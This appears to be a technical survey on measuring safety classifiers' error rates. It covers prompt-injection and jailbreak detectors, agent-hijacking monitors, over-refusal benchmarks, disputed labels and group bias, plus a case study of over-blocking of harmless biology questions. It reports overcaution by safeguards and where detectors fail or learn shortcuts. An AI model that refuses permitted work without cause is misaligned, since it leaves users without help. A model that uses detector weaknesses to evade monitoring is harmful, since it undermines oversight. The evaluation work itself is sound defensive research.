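A plot of the whole ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis shows where two classifiers' curves cross and how quickly detection falls as the threshold gets stricter. FPRs below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the width of a linear axis, but two-fifths of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.001% to 100%. Carlini and colleagues also put the TPR on a logarithmic scale, which suits privacy attacks because even a low TPR is serious. For a safety classifier, that scale leaves little space between 50% and 95%, so a linear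 TPR axis, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, is easier to read. For very strong classifiers, plotting the false-negative rate on a logarithmic axis would clearly separate 1% of attacks missed from 5%.

A logarithmic plot gives the most space to the left end of the curve, which is the least certain part. With 1,000 harmless items, one false positive is an FPR of 0.1%, and any curve drawn between zero and that point is interpolated. The plot should stop where only a few false positives remain, or show a confidence band. Tong and colleagues developed such bands, called NP-ROC bands, for choosing a target FPR and comparing classifiers.

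## Choosing test data that resembles deployment

The injection detector PIGuard had a false-positive rate of 0.3% when *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested it on two public collections of prompt injections, and 29.5% when Liu tested it on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. Both figures may be accurate, but only Liu's data resembles what an agent reads while it works. An operator who used PIGuard to protect an agent and relied on the 0.3% figure could get about a hundred times as many false alarms as expected. Unsuitable test data distorts the TPR and the AUROC just as badly.

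### What each kind of split withholds

Researchers often take training and test data from the same collection. In a random split, they shuffle the items, train on one part and test on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this until every item has been in the test part once. The classifier never trains on a test item, but it may train on items that share its task, author or template. Stricter tests withhold whole groups:

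| Test | What the classifier never sees in training | What it can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The test items | Tasks, tools, writing style and templates |
| Task-disjoint split | All items from the test tasks | Tools and the style of the collection |
| Tool-disjoint split | All tools in the test items | The style of the collection |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One whole dataset at a time | Similar datasets that remain in training |
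| Cross-benchmark test | Everything from the test benchmark | Cues that both benchmarks happen to share |

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much a detector's performance drops when it is tested on tasks absent from its training data. The detector, which Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield, examines sessions in which an agent calls tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting agents to external services. The main dataset has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks. One version of the detector used only metadata: the names of the tools, the length of their responses and a number computed from the arguments. Its AUROC was 0.898 with a random split and 0.640 when no task appeared in both training and test data. For a version that read the text of the arguments and responses, AUROC fell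 from 0.992 to 0.891.

Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. The attacks in this dataset mostly changed the content of tool calls, so a metadata detector had little signal to use on new tasks. The 0.640 is a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs, but the gap is more than twice the standard deviation.

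Even the task-disjoint split left a possible leak. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector that reads text might partly be recognising the model's style. Zavrak also pooled two datasets and added harmless sessions from a third source. The same type of detector had an AUROC of 0.917 on one dataset and 0.762 on the other, but 0.971 on the pool. Zavrak suspects that the detector used on the pool had learned to recognise the sources.

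Withholding tasks from training makes little difference if the test tasks use the same tools. Abbasi and colleagues found no clear change in AUROC on new tasks in AgentDrift, where all tasks in a domain share one set of tools. They then hid a growing share of the tool names at test time. With all names hidden, the AUROC of their neural network fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its FPR rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The AUROC of a simple logistic regression that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830. So the neural network was the worse choice for an agent with entirely new tools, even though it did better on the standard split.

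The cause was that the network represented every unfamiliar tool by an input that never appeared in training. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, the FPR stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid, and performance on the standard split did not drop. A random split would not have exposed this defect. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) uses an even stricter design, in which training and test data share no servers or tools, and training excludes 17 categories of server and three kinds of attack.

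### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Papers on jailbreak and injection detectors often combine many public datasets and randomly split the combined data into training and test sets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this practice on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract passwords, and harmless text such as office emails and ordinary instructions. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, and for each one trained a linear probe on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out.

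| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation overstated the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 corresponds to a fall in TPR from 92% to 34% at an FPR of 1%. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets did not reveal this overstatement. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on them because they came from the same sources as the training data.

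Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. Using the same activations as the Llama probe, a separate classifier identified the correct dataset for 89% of prompts.

A single FPR or TPR for "unseen data" averages over large differences between datasets, so an operator's actual error rates could be far from it. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of harmless Enron emails when its training data included other emails from that collection, and 17.4% when it didn't. At the same threshold, it flagged only 0.4% of Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions that was also absent from its training data. It caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of direct harmful requests.

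AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes. Some of the gap in pooled AUROC may arise because these probes score on slightly different scales, not because each ranks prompts badly. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, by an average of 12.5 points over five datasets that contain both classes.

It is less clear that recognising sources caused the gap. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that such features explain the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it. One, removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, made detection slightly worse, which suggests that information about source overlaps with information about harm.

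Leave-one-dataset-out tests can still be too easy. When Fomin withheld all datasets of direct harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%, so training on some of these datasets had helped the probe recognise the rest. About a tenth of the samples were also exact duplicates of harmless prompts in another dataset. The method doesn't measure performance against attackers who adapt, and it can overestimate or underestimate performance on a service whose traffic resembles none of the datasets.

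### From one benchmark to another

A cross-benchmark test is harder because the classifier learns from only one source. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic sessions and tested them on 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless runs from AgentDojo. As a control, they trained the same detectors on AgentDojo and tested them on different user tasks.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift |
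|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.741 | 0.482 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool names | 0.797 | 0.473 |
| Neural network on tool-call sequence | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Small transformer on text embeddings of each step | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.996 | 0.520 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The control clearly shows that AgentDojo wasn't simply too hard for the last three detectors, which their low scores alone couldn't rule out. The benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijacked session, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the low scores.

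AlignmentCheck, Meta's language-model monitor, had an AUROC of 0.930 on the same runs without training on either benchmark. It judges the agent's actions without reading the tool outputs, which may be why it transfers. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there, so this AUROC could be inflated.

Thresholds transferred badly to new data, even when the classifier still ranked sessions well. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its language model and the same decision rule, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. The transformer on text embeddings had AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959 when tested on whichever of AgentDrift's five domains was withheld from training. Its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks in training, but on the withheld domains its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three cases, and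 its TPR fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

An operator can adjust a threshold without labels by choosing the one that gives the expected number of alerts on local traffic. This limits the number of alerts, but it can't improve how well the classifier ranks attacks above benign sessions, which may have become worse on that traffic. Abbasi and colleagues tried this adjustment with 200 sessions from each new domain. The FPR of the logistic regression with tool names fell from over 50% to between 22% and 31%. In a similar test at a low attack rate, however, the neural network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

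### Checking for shortcuts with word counts

The word-count detector in the table above is a useful check on any benchmark. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a session, gives more weight to those that few sessions contain, and fits a logistic regression. It does not represent what the user wanted or whether an action served that purpose. If it separates the classes almost perfectly, a more elaborate detector's high score on the same data is little evidence that the elaborate detector recognises hijacking.

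On AgentDrift, the word-count detector had an AUROC of 0.999. The strongest sign of a harmless session was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of attacked ones. Removing digits or anonymising names barely changed the result, so many other traces of the generator's templates must separate the classes. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless one. They also appeared in 95% of runs where the attack failed, so they show that an injection is present but not whether it succeeded. A filter that screens incoming text only needs to find injections, but one that had learned these phrases would miss attacks that are worded differently.

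A poor result for word counts doesn't rule out other shortcuts. In AgentDrift, two measures of tool-output length provided most of the signal in the behaviour-only logistic regression when the domain was new. Llorente-Saguer found that closing punctuation alone could separate two datasets.

Synthetic data can also favour classifiers related to the model that generated it. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected 97% of harmful prompts and led by a wide margin, but part of the test set had been generated by an uncensored Mistral model. After Waibl and colleagues had an unrelated model paraphrase those prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while the other classifiers' scores hardly changed.

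### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Some test sets consist of hard negatives chosen to expose shortcuts based on alarming words. *XSTest* (2023), a small handmade set for finding chatbots that refuse too much, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that share sensitive words. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives "kill a process", a routine computing task, as an example of a safe prompt. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, along with 600 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a larger benchmark of excessive refusals. The toxic prompts are a control for models that avoid refusing harmless prompts by accepting everything. Both benchmarks were designed for chatbots, but researchers also use XSTest to test classifiers, as Llorente-Saguer did with ShieldGemma.

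NotInject is a set of hard negatives for injection detectors. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless text to find words typical of injections, such as "ignore". A language model then wrote 339 harmless prompts, each with one, two or three of these words, and people checked them. The next table shows error rates calculated from the accuracies Li and Liu reported. The other harmless prompts and the attacks in the table come from other safety benchmarks.

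| Detector | FPR on NotInject | FPR on other harmless prompts | TPR on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard and Deepset flagged nearly every harmless prompt that contained a word typical of attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of them but missed most attacks, so papers that report FPR on hard negatives should also report TPR at the same threshold.

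Hard negatives should match the harm that the classifier is supposed to detect, because a classifier can pass one set and fail another. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), ShieldGemma and a new model called LLaDA-Guard flagged no NotInject prompts, and Granite flagged 2 of the 113 with one word typical of injections and 12 of the 113 with three. These results look much better than earlier ones, but the three models mainly detect harmful content, so they are less likely to react to the vocabulary of injections. ShieldGemma did badly on XSTest in Llorente-Saguer's study.

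An FPR on hard negatives is not an estimate of the FPR in service, because the authors of these sets look for prompts that cause errors. If a share h of harmless traffic consists of hard negatives, then

overall FPR = h × FPR on hard negatives + (1 − h) × FPR on ordinary items

Suppose a classifier flags 40% of hard negatives and 0.05% of other harmless prompts. Its overall FPR is 0.09% if one in 1,000 harmless prompts is a hard negative, and 0.45% if one in 100 is. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds would give an FPR of 20%, far higher than in either case.

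A classifier with a low overall FPR can still cause serious problems for a few users. If half of a security engineer's prompts were hard negatives, the same classifier would flag a fifth of all that engineer's prompts. Papers should therefore report the FPR on ordinary traffic and the FPR on hard negatives separately, at the same threshold, so that readers can calculate the overall FPR for their own value of h.

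### Specialised classifiers and general models

The choice of harmless prompts also affects whether specialised classifiers seem better or worse than general language models. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, introduced BELLS, a benchmark with 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions in jailbreak form. They asked general models whether each prompt was harmful and compared the answers with five products sold or released as safeguards. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both direct and jailbroken harmful prompts, with an FPR of 1.5%. LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbroken prompts but almost none of the direct ones. (The main results table seems to have the headings of these two columns the wrong way round, since its figures otherwise contradict the paper's results by category.)

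They ranked the systems by a single score:

BELLS score = ¼ × TPR on direct prompts + ¼ × TPR on jailbreaks + ½ × (1 − FPR)

A classifier that never flags anything scores 0.5, and LLM Guard scored 0.70. The FPR in the formula covers only direct harmless prompts. A companion post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, explains that the researchers left out harmless requests in jailbreak form because their status is ambiguous. But the specialised systems did worst on these requests and, according to the post, flagged them even when the user wanted a recipe for hot chocolate.

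Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general capability matters more for detecting misuse than specialised training. Results from the successor study, BELLS-O, qualify that conclusion. Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems, evaluating each specialised one only on its main purpose. The specialised Qwen3Guard had a TPR of 94.9% on harmful requests without a jailbreak, about the same as the best general model, and was several times as fast. PIGuard and Lakera Guard caught more than 90% of injections, while no general model caught more than 69%. The general models were asked about harm, not injection, so better instructions might narrow this gap.

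General models did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Their median FPR on harmless requests in jailbreak form was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. Newer general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an FPR of 14.4%, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, with almost the same TPR.

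These rates were measured on hard negatives, so an operator willing to block anything that resembles a jailbreak may not mind them. They also come from few independent requests. One of the four jailbreak sets wraps a single harmless sentence in hundreds of different ways. For ordinary moderation, the harmless set has only 300 prompts, all chosen to be clearly harmless, so Qwen3Guard's FPR of 0.0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1% even on easy cases. The researchers repeated that test five times, but on the same prompts.

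A general-purpose model's result also depends on its prompt. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four differently worded prompts for detecting injections. Its TPR ranged from 11% to 93%, and the prompt with the highest TPR led it to flag 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Results reported for "Llama as a judge" therefore apply to one particular prompt, and another could give very different error rates.

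### When real traffic is private

Researchers outside AI companies may have no access to real traffic, and companies may be unable to publish their users' conversations. Public chat logs partly solve both problems. They contain the misspellings, odd requests and mixed languages that synthetic prompts often lack, and anyone can repeat a test on them. But developers may have trained their classifiers on the same logs, and results on chatbot conversations are weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on the documents and tool outputs that an agent reads.

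Later processing can also make real logs less realistic. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built a dataset for a safety classifier in Taiwan, partly from 21,012 different prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot. Automatic filters selected 930 of these for review, and annotators labelled 48 as unsafe, which is 0.23% of the chatbot prompts, though the filters may have missed some. The researchers then added 621 unsafe items from an online forum and 633 written by a language model, which raised the unsafe share of the whole dataset to 7.18%. The chatbot data suggest a much lower rate in real use, although the researchers describe 7.18% as the natural distribution in conversations with AI. They also drew the harmless examples from text that the filters had scored as low in toxicity, so an FPR measured on them would probably be too low.

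Silently scoring live traffic in a shadow deployment avoids most of these problems. The data has the right mix of users and topics, and reviewers only need to label flagged items. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 1,000,000 live prompts, reviewers read a random 200 of these flags, and 150 turn out to be false. Since almost all traffic is harmless,

FPR ≈ flag rate × share of flags that are false = 0.05% × 0.75 = 0.04%

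Without this method, reviewers would have to check up to a million prompts to measure the same rate as precisely. The method provides the best available evidence for an FPR, but it requires a running service, can't measure the TPR and is difficult for outsiders to verify. Traffic also changes, so a result from one month, such as the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured in December 2025, may not hold after a new product launches or a new type of user arrives.

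A company that keeps its harmless data private can still publish a description of it: the service and dates, the sampling method, the number of items and users, the languages, the typical length, the share of sensitive topics and how reviewers removed harmful items. It could also run a publicly released classifier on the same data and publish that classifier's FPR at a stated threshold. Outsiders could then run the released classifier on public logs to see whether the private data is easier or harder. Without this comparison, the description is weaker evidence because readers have to trust that nobody chose an easy sample.

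Operators can privately compare a public benchmark with their own traffic by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart, a method Fomin recommends for checking a collection of datasets. If the classifier can almost always distinguish the benchmark's harmless items from the operator's, the operator needs to check a threshold from the benchmark on local traffic before relying on it.

Real attacks are usually too rare to fill a test set, so even a company with plenty of traffic may have to combine its own harmless prompts with attacks from a public benchmark. If it trains a classifier on that mixture and tests it on more of the same data, the classifier can learn to distinguish the company's users from the benchmark's authors. The company can reduce this risk by taking the test attacks from a source not used in training and including harmless prompts from that source.

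## Disputed labels and uneven errors across groups

All the error rates so far compare a classifier's flags with the labels in a test set, and people often disagree about those labels. This disagreement is best documented for toxicity. Civil Comments, Jigsaw's research data set, contains about 1.8 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and most comments had four to ten raters. Researchers usually reduce the votes to one label by counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic.

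### What a majority vote discards

Under this rule, a comment with six toxic votes out of ten gets the same label as one with ten. A comment with four toxic votes counts as harmless, so flagging it is a false positive, even though four in ten readers would agree with the flag.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, measured how often a single rater disagrees with the majority. They picked one of each comment's raters at random and compared that person's rating with the majority of the others. Among harmless comments without the word "you", the single rater called 6% toxic. In their data, 7.6% of comments are toxic, so even if a rater with an FPR of 6% caught every toxic comment, 42% of that rater's flags would be wrong by the majority's standard. A filter with an FPR of 1% on such labels therefore disagrees with the majority on harmless comments less often than an ordinary rater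 does, and some of its "errors" are differences of opinion.

Papers can separate errors on clear comments from errors on disputed ones by reporting the false positive rate (FPR) at each level of rater agreement. Suppose 10,000 comments have a harmless majority label. The raters were unanimous on 9,000 of them, and the classifier flags 9 of these. On the other 1,000, at least one rater voted toxic, and the classifier flags 191. The FPR is 2.0% overall, 0.1% where the raters agreed and 19.1% where they did not. Dropping the disputed comments from the test would lower the reported FPR to 0.1%, even though a deployed filter must classify such comments too.

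### Scoring a classifier against every rater

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed comparing each prediction with the opinions of all raters instead of the majority's. Raw votes also contain slips, so the method first estimates how often raters depart from their own usual answer. In Civil Comments, some raters saw the same comment twice, which gave about 100,000 repeat ratings. If a rater departs from the usual answer with probability p, two ratings of the same comment differ with probability

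r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues calculated p separately for comments with different shares of toxic votes. For comments that 55% to 60% of raters had labeled toxic, raters contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeat ratings, which gives p = 0.176.

The next step removes the estimated slips. If a share v of the votes is toxic, the share of raters whose usual answer is "toxic" is

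q = (v − p) / (1 − 2p)

with negative results set to zero. For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, q is about 65%. The method then draws ten labels for each comment, each toxic with probability q, and calculates the usual metrics by comparing the classifier's one prediction with all ten labels.

The paper's best-known result, a fall in AUROC for toxicity from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The 0.95 is the published score of the best model at the time, and the 0.73 is the score of an imaginary "oracle" that always predicts the majority label. Gordon and colleagues also tested one real model both ways. The AUROC of this model, a neural network popular among entrants to Jigsaw's public competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726. At a threshold of 0.5, its TPR fell from 82.7% to 49.9%, while its precision barely changed.

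The oracle's TPR was 49.4%. In other words, about half of all individual "toxic" opinions concerned comments that the majority considered acceptable. Gordon and colleagues present the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could reach, but for AUROC this is too pessimistic. The oracle answers only yes or no, so its ROC curve has a single operating point and

AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

An AUROC of 0.734 then implies an FPR of 2.6%. A classifier that scored each comment by the share of raters who find it toxic would have a higher AUROC than the oracle because it would rank comments better.

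The result also depends on the estimate of p. The oracle's AUROC was 0.806 with a second way of estimating p and 0.697 with no correction for slips. On 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, the correction closed only about a third of the gap in AUROC between single ratings and people's most frequent answers. Even so, the method gave very different results on other tasks. The oracle's accuracy was 99.7% for deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses and 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles.

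The neural network in this study is long out of date, but the finding about the raters does not depend on it, because the oracle always matches the majority's label.

### Labels for AI safety data

Recent studies have found similar disagreement about whether AI conversations are harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label BeaverTails, a harm-labeled data set of prompts and answers. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples.

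One remedy is a more detailed definition of harm. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe work at Cisco on policy documents that settle borderline cases explicitly. The document for harassment alone runs to more than 300 lines. Three people and three language models from different companies each applied these documents to 392 conversations from HarmBench, judging whether the user intended harm:

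| Category | Conversations on which three people were not unanimous | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Human annotators disagreed partly because some of them assigned a conversation to a related category, such as financial harm, instead of judging whether it fit the category they were asked about.

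The definition had an even larger effect. Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, label the same conversations under six definitions, including four published by companies and standards groups. For non-violent crime, different definitions led to different labels on 21% to 59% of conversations. A classifier's measured TPR for "crime" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper prints the definition behind the labels. The definition should also specify whether it covers intent or content. If a user asks for a defamatory message and the model refuses, the conversation shows harmful intent but contains no harmful answer. A filter that screens answers should let it pass, but a test set labelled by intent would count that as a miss.

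On ordinary conversations from WildChat, pairs of models given only a paragraph-long definition disagreed on 2 to 66 per 1,000. With the detailed documents, pairs of the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, but 3 per 1,000 is still three times an FPR of 0.1%. At such low rates, the choice of labeller can determine whether a classifier appears to meet its target.

Models can also agree on the wrong label. Yue and Vance used Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to label 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". All seven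 language models in the study had this bias to some degree.

Overall agreement with the crowd did not reveal the problem. On a 5% sample, with both models flagging as many comments as the crowd, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did (Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 against 0.26). But Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising as threads got deeper, because deeper replies address other people more often. Gemma's labels, like the crowd's, showed a slight fall. If an evaluator used Haiku to label a test set, the test would count a toxicity filter's mistakes as correct when the filter had the same bias.

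Keeping the individual votes lets later researchers check such things, though it doesn't resolve every dispute. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) points out that a split vote may mean that a comment is subtle or that some raters made a mistake. Repeat ratings like those Gordon and colleagues used help to distinguish the two, but few data sets have them. Operators can also use disagreement to choose items for human review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) takes the quarter of hate-speech items with the most rater disagreement as candidates and tests how well language models can identify them.

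### How an average hides a group

Errors that are rare overall can fall mostly on one group of people. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied toxicity classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in toxic training comments, so the classifiers learned to treat the words as a sign of toxicity. The researchers showed this with template sentences in which only the identity term changed.

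Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced a similar bias to the raters. They found that features of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used data sets, and that models trained on the data acquired the same bias. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was written in this dialect or by someone who identified as African American.

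Biased labels also hide the bias of a classifier tested on them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless posts in a dialect, and the raters wrongly label 100 of them toxic. A classifier with the same bias flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. The paper would report an FPR of 5% for the dialect (45 of 900), although the true rate is 13.5% (135 of 1,000). The 90 flags on mislabeled posts would count as true positives and raise the measured TPR.

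Where the labels are reliable, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, offer three versions of AUROC for finding differences between groups. They divide the test comments into those that mention a group and the rest, which they call the background:

Subgroup AUC = P(s(toxic, group) > s(harmless, group))

BPSN AUC = P(s(toxic, background) > s(harmless, group))

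BNSP AUC = P(s(toxic, group) > s(harmless, background))

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative". A low value means harmless comments about the group often score above toxic comments about other things, so the group will have false positives at many thresholds. BNSP is the reverse, and a low value indicates missed toxicity in comments about the group. A low subgroup AUC means the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments poorly within the group.

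Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw applied the measures to Perspective. On template sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later version, trained with additional harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. The two versions differed much less on real comments of all lengths, which suggests that the improvement did not extend to longer comments.

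A large gap in error rates between groups can have almost no effect on the overall AUROC. Suppose 2% of harmless posts and 2% of harmful posts mention a certain group. Scores for all other posts are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless posts and 3 for harmful ones. Posts that mention the group score one point higher in both classes. The operator sets a single threshold that gives an overall FPR of 1%.

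| | Posts about the group | All other posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| FPR | 8.3% | 0.85% | 1.0% |
| TPR | 95% | 73% | 73% |

Harmless posts about the group trigger false alarms more than eight times as often as the average post. The BPSN AUC of 0.92 shows this problem, but the subgroup AUC does not, because the classifier ranks posts within the group as well as it ranks any others. A deployment claim also needs each group's FPR and TPR at the chosen threshold. A single summary of the gaps is less useful. For example, the false positive equality difference, listed in the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), does not show which group has the problem because it adds up the distances between each group's FPR and the overall FPR.

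Low error rates are hard to measure for small groups. Civil Comments includes 1,291 comments that mention heterosexual people, about 1,000 of them harmless by majority vote. Even if a classifier flagged none of these harmless comments, the upper bound on its FPR for that group would still be 0.3%.

Once Perspective closes, researchers will be unable to run new tests on it, including tests on other groups or dialects. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure, and it offers no help with moving to another. Outsiders could measure Perspective's uneven errors but not explain them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, and Jigsaw never documented who the raters were or how it collected their labels. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored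 a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number of prompts above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so old results will still have a reference point.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

An average can hide how safeguards affect one group of users, as it did for people with biology questions when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 9 June 2026). Anthropic stated in its launch post that the safeguards triggered a fallback to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but also that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the older Opus 4.8 for the time being.

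A low average fallback rate can hide a high rate in one field. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and 95% of those triggered a fallback, they would add only about 2.9 percentage points to the average. A biology student would seldom get an answer from Fable 5, even though a programmer might hardly notice the filter. Anthropic did not publish fallback rates by field or profession.

Anthropic said it blocked so much partly because its earlier filters had covered only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough. It was also concerned about well-resourced malicious actors, and its tests showed that the underlying model could do real scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did. The same skill could help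 someone design a dangerous virus. In August, Anthropic added that skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Understanding AI wrote that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but "intellectually consistent". He more strongly criticized hidden restrictions on AI research, which Anthropic soon replaced with visible ones. Such user complaints show that the filters blocked harmless questions, but not how often.

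In explaining the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, Anthropic divides requests into four bands, from clearly harmful to clearly benign. Dual-use requests, which could serve either purpose, are next to the clearly harmful band. Between them and the clearly benign requests is a "safety margin" of very likely benign requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. This margin was very wide at launch. Anthropic narrowed it by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retraining the classifier. After the update, Fable 5 still sent dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

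The 85% reduction covers only biology fallbacks, but the 5% from the launch also includes fallbacks for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the new total depends on biology's share. If the original total was exactly 5%, the update would have reduced it to about 2.9% if biology caused half of the fallbacks, or about 1.2% if it caused nine-tenths. The 85% and 5% figures describe earlier versions of the safeguards, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists two newer models.

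### When a deliberate block is a false positive

Suppose a vaccine researcher asks Fable 5 a dual-use question, and a classifier flags it, so a weaker model answers instead. The request was harmless, so the flag was a false positive in the ordinary sense. But if a false positive is defined as a flag on something the policy allows, this flag doesn't count as one, because the policy covers dual-use questions and Anthropic trained the classifier to flag them.

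Anthropic's usage is between the two. It defines false positives as flags on "out-of-scope content". This includes very low-risk requests in the safety margin, even though Anthropic blocks those on purpose, but does not seem to include dual-use requests from legitimate researchers.

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Of 10,000 biology requests, 10 are harmful, 490 are dual-use questions from legitimate researchers, and 9,500 are other harmless questions. At launch, the policy is to block all biology, and the classifier flags 9,500 requests, made up of all 500 harmful and dual-use requests and 9,000 others. After an update, it flags 85% fewer, or 1,425, made up of the same 500 requests and 925 others. Of those 925, 800 are in a narrower safety margin, where the classifier flags every request.

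| What counts as a false positive | At launch | After the update | FPR after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
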